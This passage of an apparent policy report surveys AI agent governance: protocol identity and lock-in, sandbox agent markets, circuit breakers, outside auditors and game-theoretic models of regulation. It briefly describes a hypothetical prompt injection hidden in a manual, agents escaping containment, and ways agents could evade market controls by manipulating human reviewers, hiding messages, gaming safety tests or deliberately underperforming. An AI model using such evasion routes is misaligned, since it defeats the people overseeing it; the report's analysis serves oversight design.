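AGNTCY concludes that permission should be granted for a task rather than to an agent. Narrower permissions would limit the damage from an agent that stays within the system. But a permission check applies only to requests that pass through it, and the Hugging Face agents found a way around their containment.

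An honest agent with a valid identity can also do harm on someone else's behalf. Suppose the importer's manual contains a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to send out the translation firm's customer list. If the firm's agent obeys, its card, badge and token all remain valid, and the log accurately records a transfer the firm did not want.

Identity is useful mainly because it gives other people someone to hold responsible. The importer can stop dealing with the translation firm, complain to a regulator or sue. Törnberg wants operators to be accountable in this way. That works only if they can't easily discard an identity with a bad reputation, so markets for agents also need rules about reputation.

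### Lock-in, surveillance and control

Once thousands of companies depend on a protocol, its early mistakes become hard to correct. If MCP made authorization compulsory tomorrow, servers without it would no longer comply. Its maintainers try to tighten rules in stages. To prevent an attack in which an agent confuses one authorization server with another, the July revision recommends that these servers name themselves in their replies and requires agents to check any name they receive. A later version is expected to make naming compulsory. Model Context Protocol (2026) also introduced a formal policy for retiring old features. Shared protocols can also reduce lock-in to AI providers. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that housing A2A and MCP together could make it easier for companies to switch.

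Better identification also means more surveillance. AGNTCY's sample authorization contains an employee's email address, the agents involved and the action approved. A company that stored thousands of these could reconstruct much of a supplier's business, and a government could demand the records. Some credentials let the holder prove a single fact, such as authority to spend $800, without revealing a name. This hides the employee's name from the seller, but somebody must still be able to connect the credential to a person to investigate a fraud. Public logs can expose information too. For example, certificate logs let anyone read the names of internal websites that companies never meant to advertise.

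A few large firms have considerable influence over the agent standards. TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)* lists eight top-tier members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each has one seat on the committee that reviews proposed new projects. Outsiders can read the specifications and publish rival ones, but a rival has little chance if the largest platforms ignore it. The certificate logs had the same weakness, since Google designed the system, ran some of the logs and enforced the rules through its browser. Google's interest in protecting its users matched the public's, but a rule on agents that favoured one company's cloud service could spread in the same way.

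In *Dangerous Protocols*, Asparouhova (2023) objects to the common belief that protocols free people from powerful platforms. She defines protocols as "procedural systems of social control that simplify communication between actors". A protocol makes people's lives easier by taking decisions away from them, and it gains legitimacy the more they use it. Eventually they may defend it as their own choice. Resistance tends to fail because there is no clear authority to overthrow, and leaving means giving up the network. In her view, a protocol becomes outright bad when it no longer serves its participants' goals and they can't leave.

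Most of her examples concern human habits and opinions. Her picture of a protocol without a ruler only partly fits agent standards, because a foundation committee and a browser maker are visible authorities that people can lobby or regulate. Her warning about exit applies more directly. A small translation firm whose agent fails a large buyer's badge check may lose the order without learning why, and if every large buyer uses the same check, the firm has nowhere else to sell.

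Asparouhova and others drew up a "Kafka Index" of warning signs for such cases, including hidden feedback, failures that participants can't explain, and the absence of alternatives. Agent protocols explain technical failures fairly well. A2A has named errors, and an MCP server should report which permission an agent lacks, but neither protocol gives the translation firm a person it can appeal to.

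## Markets designed for AI agents

Shared protocols let agents find and pay one another, but they don't determine what an agent has to pay for, how much it may own or when trading should stop. Whoever runs a market can set those terms. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. A companion paper from an overlapping team at Google DeepMind, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes such markets as a way to keep advanced AI safe. Krier is one of its co-authors.

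### General ability spread across a network

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build such a system and can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of specialized agents that together can do tasks none of them could do alone. In their example of a financial report, one agent divides up the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to look for trends. The first agent then writes the summary.

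The best models are too expensive for most routine tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialized agents. Protocols such as A2A and MCP make these agents easier to combine. If general ability emerged from such combinations, no developer would have planned it, and people might not recognize it immediately.

As evidence for the hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a broad range of subjects. They would also track how hard those problems are, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information. They don't say how broad the range must be, and they accept that the change could be too gradual to have a clear start.

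The hypothesis would look weaker if single models matched the best groups at a similar cost. According to the 2025 paper, most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In May 2026, METR put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Better single models reduce the need for a network, although they also work better in groups. The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence. The agents probably achieved more together than one could have alone, but nearly all of them ran on the same model, so they were more like copies of one agent than a group of different specialists.

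### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence, and market design is the one they develop furthest. Another layer sets minimum standards that require each agent to resist manipulation, leave an audit trail, and stop when an authorized overseer tells it to. Stopping is harder in a network because an agent may have passed parts of its job to other agents, which the operator must also find and stop.

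In the monitoring layer, software and trained people watch the whole market, attack it to find weaknesses, and reconstruct how failures happened. The regulatory layer includes insurance with premiums that rise with risk, international agreements, and liability for harm that several agents cause together. Corporate law offers a model for this liability because it can hold a firm responsible without dividing the blame among its employees.

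The layers protect one another only if they don't all fail for the same reason. The proposal is a version of the weak claim, because it requires every agent to be aligned before entering the market.

### Separation from the human economy

A sandbox economy can be built deliberately, or it can grow by accident as companies put agents to work. It can also be more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the outside economy affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, by default, it will be accidental and highly permeable. No single company can prevent this, because walling off its own agents doesn't stop other companies from connecting theirs.

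In the preferred design, the operator controls every connection between the market and the outside world. Agents get outside data through approved gateways instead of the open web. Any attempt to move money, run code or send a message outside can trigger a human check. A separate currency for agents adds protection because the operator can limit how much of it anyone converts into dollars. An agent might defeat the human check by manipulating the reviewers or sending more requests than they can read. It might also hide information in a message that looks harmless.

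Tomašev and colleagues call a fully sealed market "useless", although it would avoid these problems. One pilot project they suggest would have agents manage electricity on a university campus. If the agents trade only simulated power, they can do no harm but also save no money. Once their trades control real batteries and heating, the campus can cut its bills, but a burst of bad trades can leave a laboratory without power. Requiring human approval for every trade would reduce that risk but remove much of the speed that makes agents useful.

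The danger also grows with the share of economic activity that passes through the market. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend small trials on specific problems and expect higher-risk industries to test agents in a sealed market first.

### Charging agents for the costs they cause

Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. An agent could game this by behaving carefully only during tests, which is one reason to repeat them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a 2026 proposal for governing agent economies, acknowledges that its rules against monopoly don't specifically address this problem.

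A market can also include a fee for harming others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. Suppose many agents share a database, and one fills it with near-duplicates that make everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The operator could compare each new entry with existing ones and charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant. But an agent could avoid the fee by inventing claims that look new, so the operator would also have to check whether entries are true.

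The same principle can ration computing time. In this invented example, 60 agents each want to run one job in the same hour. Each bids what its job would be worth on an idle machine, and the bids range from $60 down to $1. Jobs slow each other down, so when *n* jobs run, delay costs each of their agents $*n*. Without a charge, an agent runs its job if the job is worth more than the agent's own delay, so the 30 highest bidders run theirs. The lowest of these bidders gains only $1 from its $31 job but costs the other 29 agents $1 each.

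Now suppose the operator charges $20 a job, which is the total delay a 21st job would impose on the other 20. The agent with the $41 job still gains $1 after $20 of delay and the $20 charge. The agent with the $40 job would face $21 of delay and lose $1, so it stays out.

| | No charge | $20 charge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jobs run | 30 | 20 |
| Value of jobs | $1,365 | $1,010 |
| Cost of delay | $900 | $400 |
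| Net benefit | $465 | $610 |
| Charges paid to the operator | $0 | $400 |
| Left for the agents before any refund | $465 | $210 |

Running 20 jobs gives the largest net benefit, but the charge leaves the agents as a group worse off unless the operator returns the money. An equal refund would give each of the 60 agents about $6.67. Even then, each agent that still runs a job would be about $3.33 worse off than with no charge, so the owners of those agents might oppose the charge.

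The refund also gives owners an incentive to cheat, because they could register a thousand idle agents and collect a thousand refunds. The operator would need to pay refunds to verified people or companies instead of to each agent. It should also charge for processor time rather than for each job, or agents will bundle several jobs into one. The hardest part may be estimating the cost of delay, which is higher for an urgent job than for one that can wait until night.

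Tomašev and colleagues also consider a tiny tax on every interaction between agents. This would discourage agents from sending thousands of offers when they haggle, but it would also tax useful questions.

### Reputation, bonds and caps

A market can use an agent's history to judge its reliability. The marketplace could issue a signed credential for each completed sale, which future buyers could verify. An agent that committed a serious breach would lose its credentials and have its assets frozen. An agent could game this system by doing many small jobs honestly before committing one large fraud, or by trading with other agents under the same owner to build a false record. Monitors can look for money that moves in circles, although a patient cheat could make the pattern harder to see.

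Tomašev and colleagues would also require an agent to post a bond before taking on a high-stakes task. The agent forfeits the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently, even if its owner has abandoned the agent's identity. Like the fines for collusion, a bond deters fraud only if it is large enough to offset the chance of escaping detection. A dishonest agent may therefore focus on deceiving the overseer. Large bonds also exclude owners with little money.

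Other controls limit how fast an agent or group can grow. The operator would measure each one's share of computing power, how quickly it creates new agents, and any sudden jump in its test scores. The operator would quarantine any agent or group that crossed a threshold and impose strict quotas on it. A group could try to avoid this by dividing its holdings among agents that appear unrelated, or by deliberately doing badly on the tests.

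Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want overseers to keep thresholds secret and change them. A governance graph, by contrast, relies on agents knowing the rules and penalties in advance. A market could publish its rules and penalties but hide the exact settings of its detectors. However, hiding the settings would make it harder for an honest owner to challenge a false alarm.

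### Automatic halts and the flash crash

A circuit breaker automatically slows or stops a market when activity looks dangerous. In an agent market, the trigger might be a surge in transactions, one group taking over a resource, or new tools appearing unusually quickly. Tomašev and colleagues would first raise fees or slow access for part of the market, and pause all non-essential activity only if necessary. An agent could avoid triggering a halt by spreading out its transactions. It might also trigger one deliberately to block a rival's deal.

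US stock markets have had rules for market-wide trading halts since 1988, but these did not stop the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Share prices had already fallen that day amid worries about Greek debt. The major indices then fell another 5–6% within minutes before recovering almost as quickly, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

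One large trader was using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, passed contracts back and forth in what the official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), calls a "hot-potato" effect. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster even though there were few new buyers. The exchange limited each order to 2,000 contracts, but that couldn't stop a program that sold in small orders.

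At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds after a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second, Duffy (2010) testified for CME, the exchange's owner. Prices steadied and began to recover, even though the program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This is encouraging for agent markets because a pause too short for most people to react was apparently long enough for automated traders to return with new orders.

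Individual shares kept falling. *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement by Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, describes how traders exploiting price differences spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders moved to exchanges that had not. Less than two minutes after it slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture, one of the firm's shares sold elsewhere for one cent. The market-wide halt never started because the Dow Jones index fell about 9%, short of the required 10%.

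CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) blamed the flash crash on the stock exchanges' inconsistent rules and found no sign that automated trading in CME's own futures had caused it. CME had an interest in that conclusion, and regulators later traced the crash to a large sale on its market. But CME was right that markets should coordinate their rules, because halting one agent market would achieve little if agents could take the same business to another.

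### What later halts showed

That same month, exchanges proposed a five-minute pause across all markets for any S&P 500 share that moved more than 10% in five minutes, as the SEC told lawmakers. In 2013, they began replacing these pauses with "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading when a price move looks more than momentary. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes how the exchanges also lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts to falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, and measured them by the broader S&P 500.

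The new rules also caused problems. On August 24, 2015, some shares paused repeatedly, so exchanges now hold an auction to find a reliable price before trading resumes. The price bands were also twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, and more than 21% of all limit events and pauses came in the five minutes after they narrowed. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) ended the wider morning bands and made the system permanent. It cites evidence from the agency's economists that the bands reduced extreme temporary price swings compared with the earlier pauses, although the result depended on the method.

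Market-wide halts had a harder test in March 2020, when pandemic fears triggered four 15-minute halts in ten days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, but the group's members came from exchanges, their regulatory body and trading firms. A halt can give buyers time to return, but it can't reverse a fall caused by bad news. On March 16, trading halted one second after the market opened, and the S&P 500 still ended the day down 12%.

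Other studies are broadly favourable to circuit breakers. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that purchases of the hardest-hit shares increased. Critics also worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, from the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back instead. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to speed up as they neared the threshold, which fits a magnet effect but could also reflect worsening news. The evidence comes from four halts in one crisis, which is too few to settle the question.

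Stock exchanges can measure trouble by price, which agent markets may be unable to do. A market in data, tools and tasks has no equivalent of a stock index, and a surge in transactions may just mean a busy day. Halting such a market may also be riskier than halting a stock exchange, because an agent might be interrupted halfway through moving a hospital's records, whereas a shareholder can usually wait 15 minutes to trade.

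### Owners of better agents

Even a stable market may favour people with better agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Agents can negotiate far more often than people, so small advantages could add up. People with better agents could then spend their gains on even better ones.

The computing auction above has a related problem, because a $60 bid may reflect a rich owner rather than an important job. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a remedy from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin and propose giving every user the same amount of agent currency. Suppose two people want the same holiday apartment. The one who cares more about it can outbid the other, who keeps more currency for something else. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither would prefer what the other ended up with, including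 any unspent currency.

Even if agents have equal budgets, a better one may bid more cleverly or get more from the same computing time. If people can buy extra currency with dollars, wealthier people regain their advantage. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would have no say in the auction.

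## Independent auditors and verification organizations

A market that rewards careful agents with safety certificates needs someone to issue the certificates and someone to catch those that are undeserved. The safety claims of companies that develop AI models need checking too. Government agencies seldom have enough engineers to examine a frontier model, and the developers, who do, have an incentive to report favorable results. Lawmakers and companies have therefore begun to bring in outside auditors and evaluators.

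### A market for regulators

The most ambitious scheme is regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) starts from two weaknesses in existing regulation. Governments struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements quickly enough. Industry bodies can write technical standards, but many of the choices involve values, such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring program, and voters can't remove the people who make those choices.

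Under this scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, either companies or non-profits, once each shows that its methods achieve the outcome. Every carmaker must buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its requirements, but can switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but they aren't supposed to compete on safety, because the licence sets a level that all of them must reach.

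The carmaker pays its regulator's fees, and taxpayers pay for the government's checks on the regulators. The regulator sees the most detail. It might require access to driving data from every vehicle and use machine learning to find risky behaviour. It can fine a carmaker with the government's authorization. The government could track accidents among each regulator's clients, and suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator with poor results.

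Officials would then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Hadfield and Clark also expect the fees to draw investors and engineers into building better oversight tools. A regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a developer might gain access to all of them through one contract, even if their governments never agreed on common rules.

The scheme works best where harm happens often enough to be counted. For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark use the example of someone misusing a model to make a biological weapon. Governments cannot compare regulators by waiting for such attacks, so developers would instead have to hire a licensed company to red-team their models, or attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose testing justified "high confidence" that a model did not make it easier for terrorists to produce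 certain toxins. The group would have to define "high confidence" and keep revising the definition, which takes much of the expertise that governments lack.

Competition between regulators could also fail. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers can't support a competitive market of regulators, and few companies build frontier models. A regulator with few possible clients may help them cheat to avoid losing them. The main safeguard is the threat that the regulator will lose its licence, and Hadfield and Clark accept that this threat won't work if governments lack the will to act on it.

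### How SB 813 changed

California considered a bill with some of these features. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of the bill's versions. As it stood in spring 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would have had the state attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms. Each organization would certify AI models and applications and revoke certification from any that did not meet its requirements.

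If a certified model had injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given developers a reason to pay for certification, but also to look for the least demanding certifier, because every certificate would have brought the same protection. The attorney general's review of each certifier's plan would have been the main barrier to lax certifiers.

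In January 2026, McNerney rewrote the bill without the presumption. A new California AI Standards and Safety Commission would designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) to assess AI risks. By summer, the bill also called for the commission to develop standards for AI auditors. A California State Assembly analysis describes audits that would check a system against state law or an "advanced safety standard".

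In August, lawmakers dropped the commission too and gave a smaller set of tasks to the state's existing Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed law. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and develop procedures for suspending or terminating their designation. It must consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses, and material misrepresentations in audit reports. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

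An independent verification organization (IVO) can charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer can cite it but gets no presumption in its favour. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" and says it takes effect on January 1, which is a year before the agency's deadline.

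SB 813 keeps something like the licence in Hadfield and Clark's scheme but leaves out the required outcomes and the duty to buy oversight. An independent verification organization that loses its designation loses a mark of approval, but the law doesn't stop it from assessing models.

From January 1, 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will allow only auditors on a public state register to conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines these as audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must avoid financial interests and relationships that would impair their independence. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final ban applies only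 during the audit.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

### The Illinois audit requirement

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and examine both the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

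The developer hires the auditor and must give the auditor the materials it reasonably needs. The fee can't depend on the findings, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and neither company can have any other financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A guide from Carahsoft, a technology vendor, lists the maximum penalty for breaking the law as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

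The audit covers how well a developer follows its own published safety framework. Even if the auditor is fully independent, the developer writes much of the standard, so the audit is easier to pass for a company that promises less. Hadfield and Clark's scheme avoids this problem by having the government set the required outcome.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor will assess both the monitoring and the internal checks, and a committee of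 independent directors will review the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Separately, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned might therefore face legal action under existing law.

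Two months later, after a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and each hire their own external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date.

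### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving it. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

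Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, partly to protect trade secrets.

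OpenAI has promised a similar programme. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's premises, but that review covered only one incident. In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described the programme as a promise.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

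Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. METR's right to publish answers part of the criticism, because METR can now warn the public about a problem that Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet, though it can't order Anthropic to fix the problem. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't make its examiners leave, and they report to an agency with legal power over it.

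The arrangements differ most in what a developer must do and what happens if it doesn't.

| | Outside review | Timing | Consequence for a developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Optional | Criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required every year | From January 1, 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| White House accord | Promised | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | No formal penalty |
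| Anthropic and METR | Promised, now under way | Since October 2026 | Public criticism |

METR probably has the deepest access of any of these reviewers, but that access depends on Anthropic's consent. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to the materials it needs, although the public may learn less from a high-level summary of the audit than from METR's own reports.

### When the client chooses the auditor

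In all of these arrangements, the developer chooses who examines it. California and Illinois both forbid fees that depend on the result, but a conflict of interest remains because the result can still affect whether the developer rehires the auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. A harsh first report puts the remaining $18 million at risk, even though the fee for that report is fixed. A non-profit such as METR can face similar pressure, because it can't study a company's unreleased models if the company denies it access.

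Credit ratings show how badly auditing can fail when auditors depend on the companies they audit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and a bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies also misjudged how far house prices could fall, so the conflict of interest doesn't explain every bad rating. But little counteracted that conflict because, as Hadfield and Clark point out, the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and the government did not formally oversee them.

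The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A US House committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the Boeing employees with this role who answered an internal survey had perceived undue pressure.

Hadfield and Clark put much of the blame on the FAA's underfunded oversight, which government inspectors had repeatedly criticized before the crashes. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes. The closest parallel to this delegation in the White House accord is the internal team, whose members will check their own employer's controls.

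### Evidence on remedies

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team revisited some plants to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

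Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was complying, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution. However, the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

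Liability has a weaker record. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to sue credit rating agencies. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative to investors. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being more pessimistic, without becoming more accurate. An AI auditor that feared lawsuits might likewise fill its reports with warnings that don't help anyone decide whether to release a model. The study compares ratings before and after a law that changed many things at once, so liability may not be the only cause. The same act required the SEC to study a system for assigning rating agencies to certain securities, but the SEC never adopted one.

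The evidence for inspecting auditors is more encouraging. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some countries refused to let it inspect firms there. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Countries that allow inspections may differ from the others in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

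The accord's signatories have announced no such check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and might benefit from stricter rules.

These remedies would be harder to apply to AI than to factories. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the smoke from a chimney, but no instrument can measure a model's hidden aims. Inspectors could still repeat a sample of an auditor's tests, or plant a known flaw in a copy of a developer's safeguards and see whether the auditor finds it. Random assignment requires a supply of qualified evaluators, because a draw from a small pool might send a cybersecurity specialist to assess biological risks. It also requires a law that makes developers accept the auditor assigned to them. Illinois could add this to its existing requirement and collect developers' fees in a common fund. California's agency can't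 assign auditors to companies that don't have to hire one, but it could include repeat tests in its procedures for revoking an IVO's designation.

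## Formal models of how AI governance evolves

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, and so may a regulator whose budget does not depend on whether it inspects anyone. The effects of such incentives are harder to predict when users, developers and regulators all respond to one another. Some researchers have tried to predict them using evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists developed to study animal behaviour.

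In evolutionary game theory, each member of a population follows a strategy, and strategies that do better than average become more common. This can happen because successful animals have more offspring, or because companies copy competitors that are doing well. No one has to calculate the best strategy or understand the whole situation.

Replicator dynamics are the equations that describe this process. Let *y* be the share of developers that comply with safety rules, and let *A* be how much more a complying developer earns than one that cuts corners. Then

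rate of change of *y* = *y*(1 − *y*)*A*.

Compliance spreads when *A* is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The factor *y*(1 − *y*) is largest when developers are evenly divided. It is zero when they all behave alike, because there is no other behavior to copy.

### Users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) applies these equations to three populations: users, developers and regulators. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or don't use it. Developers either comply with safety rules or don't, and regulators either enforce the rules or cut corners to save money. Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator, all chosen at random. The regulators can be private firms to which a government has delegated enforcement, as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets.

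| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---:|
| *x* | Share of users who trust | 0.8 |
| *y* | Share of developers who comply | 0.5 |
| *z* | Share of regulators who enforce | 0.6 |
| c_P | Extra cost of building a safe system | 0.5 |
| u | Penalty for an unsafe developer that an enforcing regulator catches | 1.5 |
| c_R | Cost of writing rules and being able to detect breaches | 0.5 |
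| v | Further cost to the regulator of punishing a developer | 0.5 |
| b_R | Regulator's income when a user adopts the system | 4 |
| b_fo | Regulator's reward for catching an unsafe developer | 0 |

A user who adopts a safe system gains b_U. An unsafe system gives ε times as much, where ε is at most 1 and is negative if the system does more harm than good. A user who trusts therefore gains b_U[*y* + ε(1 − *y*)] on average, where *y* is the share of developers who comply. If ε is −0.5, for example, trusting benefits the user only when more than a third of developers comply.

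A developer earns b_P from each adoption. Suppose the user adopts the system and the regulator enforces the rules. A complying developer then gets b_P − c_P and an unsafe one gets b_P − u, so complying is better by u − c_P. In every other encounter, complying just costs c_P. Since the chance of meeting both a trusting user and an enforcing regulator is *xz*, the developers' average advantage from complying is

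−c_P + u*xz*.

This resembles Ostrom's condition for deterrence, but the chance of being fined is now *xz*, which changes with the choices of users and regulators.

### Why regulators stop enforcing

A regulator earns b_R whenever a user adopts the system, whether or not the regulator has done its job. That income therefore cancels out when enforcing regulators are compared with lax ones. What remains is the cost c_R, which an enforcing regulator always pays, and the cost v, which it pays when a user has adopted an unsafe system. The regulators' advantage from enforcing is

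−c_R − *x*(1 − *y*)v.

Both terms are costs, and c_R is positive, so the total is negative whatever *x* and *y* are. Lax regulators always do better, and others copy them until nobody enforces. Once *z* reaches zero, complying only costs developers c_P, so they stop complying too. If users still gain something from unsafe systems (ε above zero), they keep adopting them; otherwise, trust disappears. Raising the penalty u doesn't prevent either outcome, because u doesn't appear in the regulators' formula.

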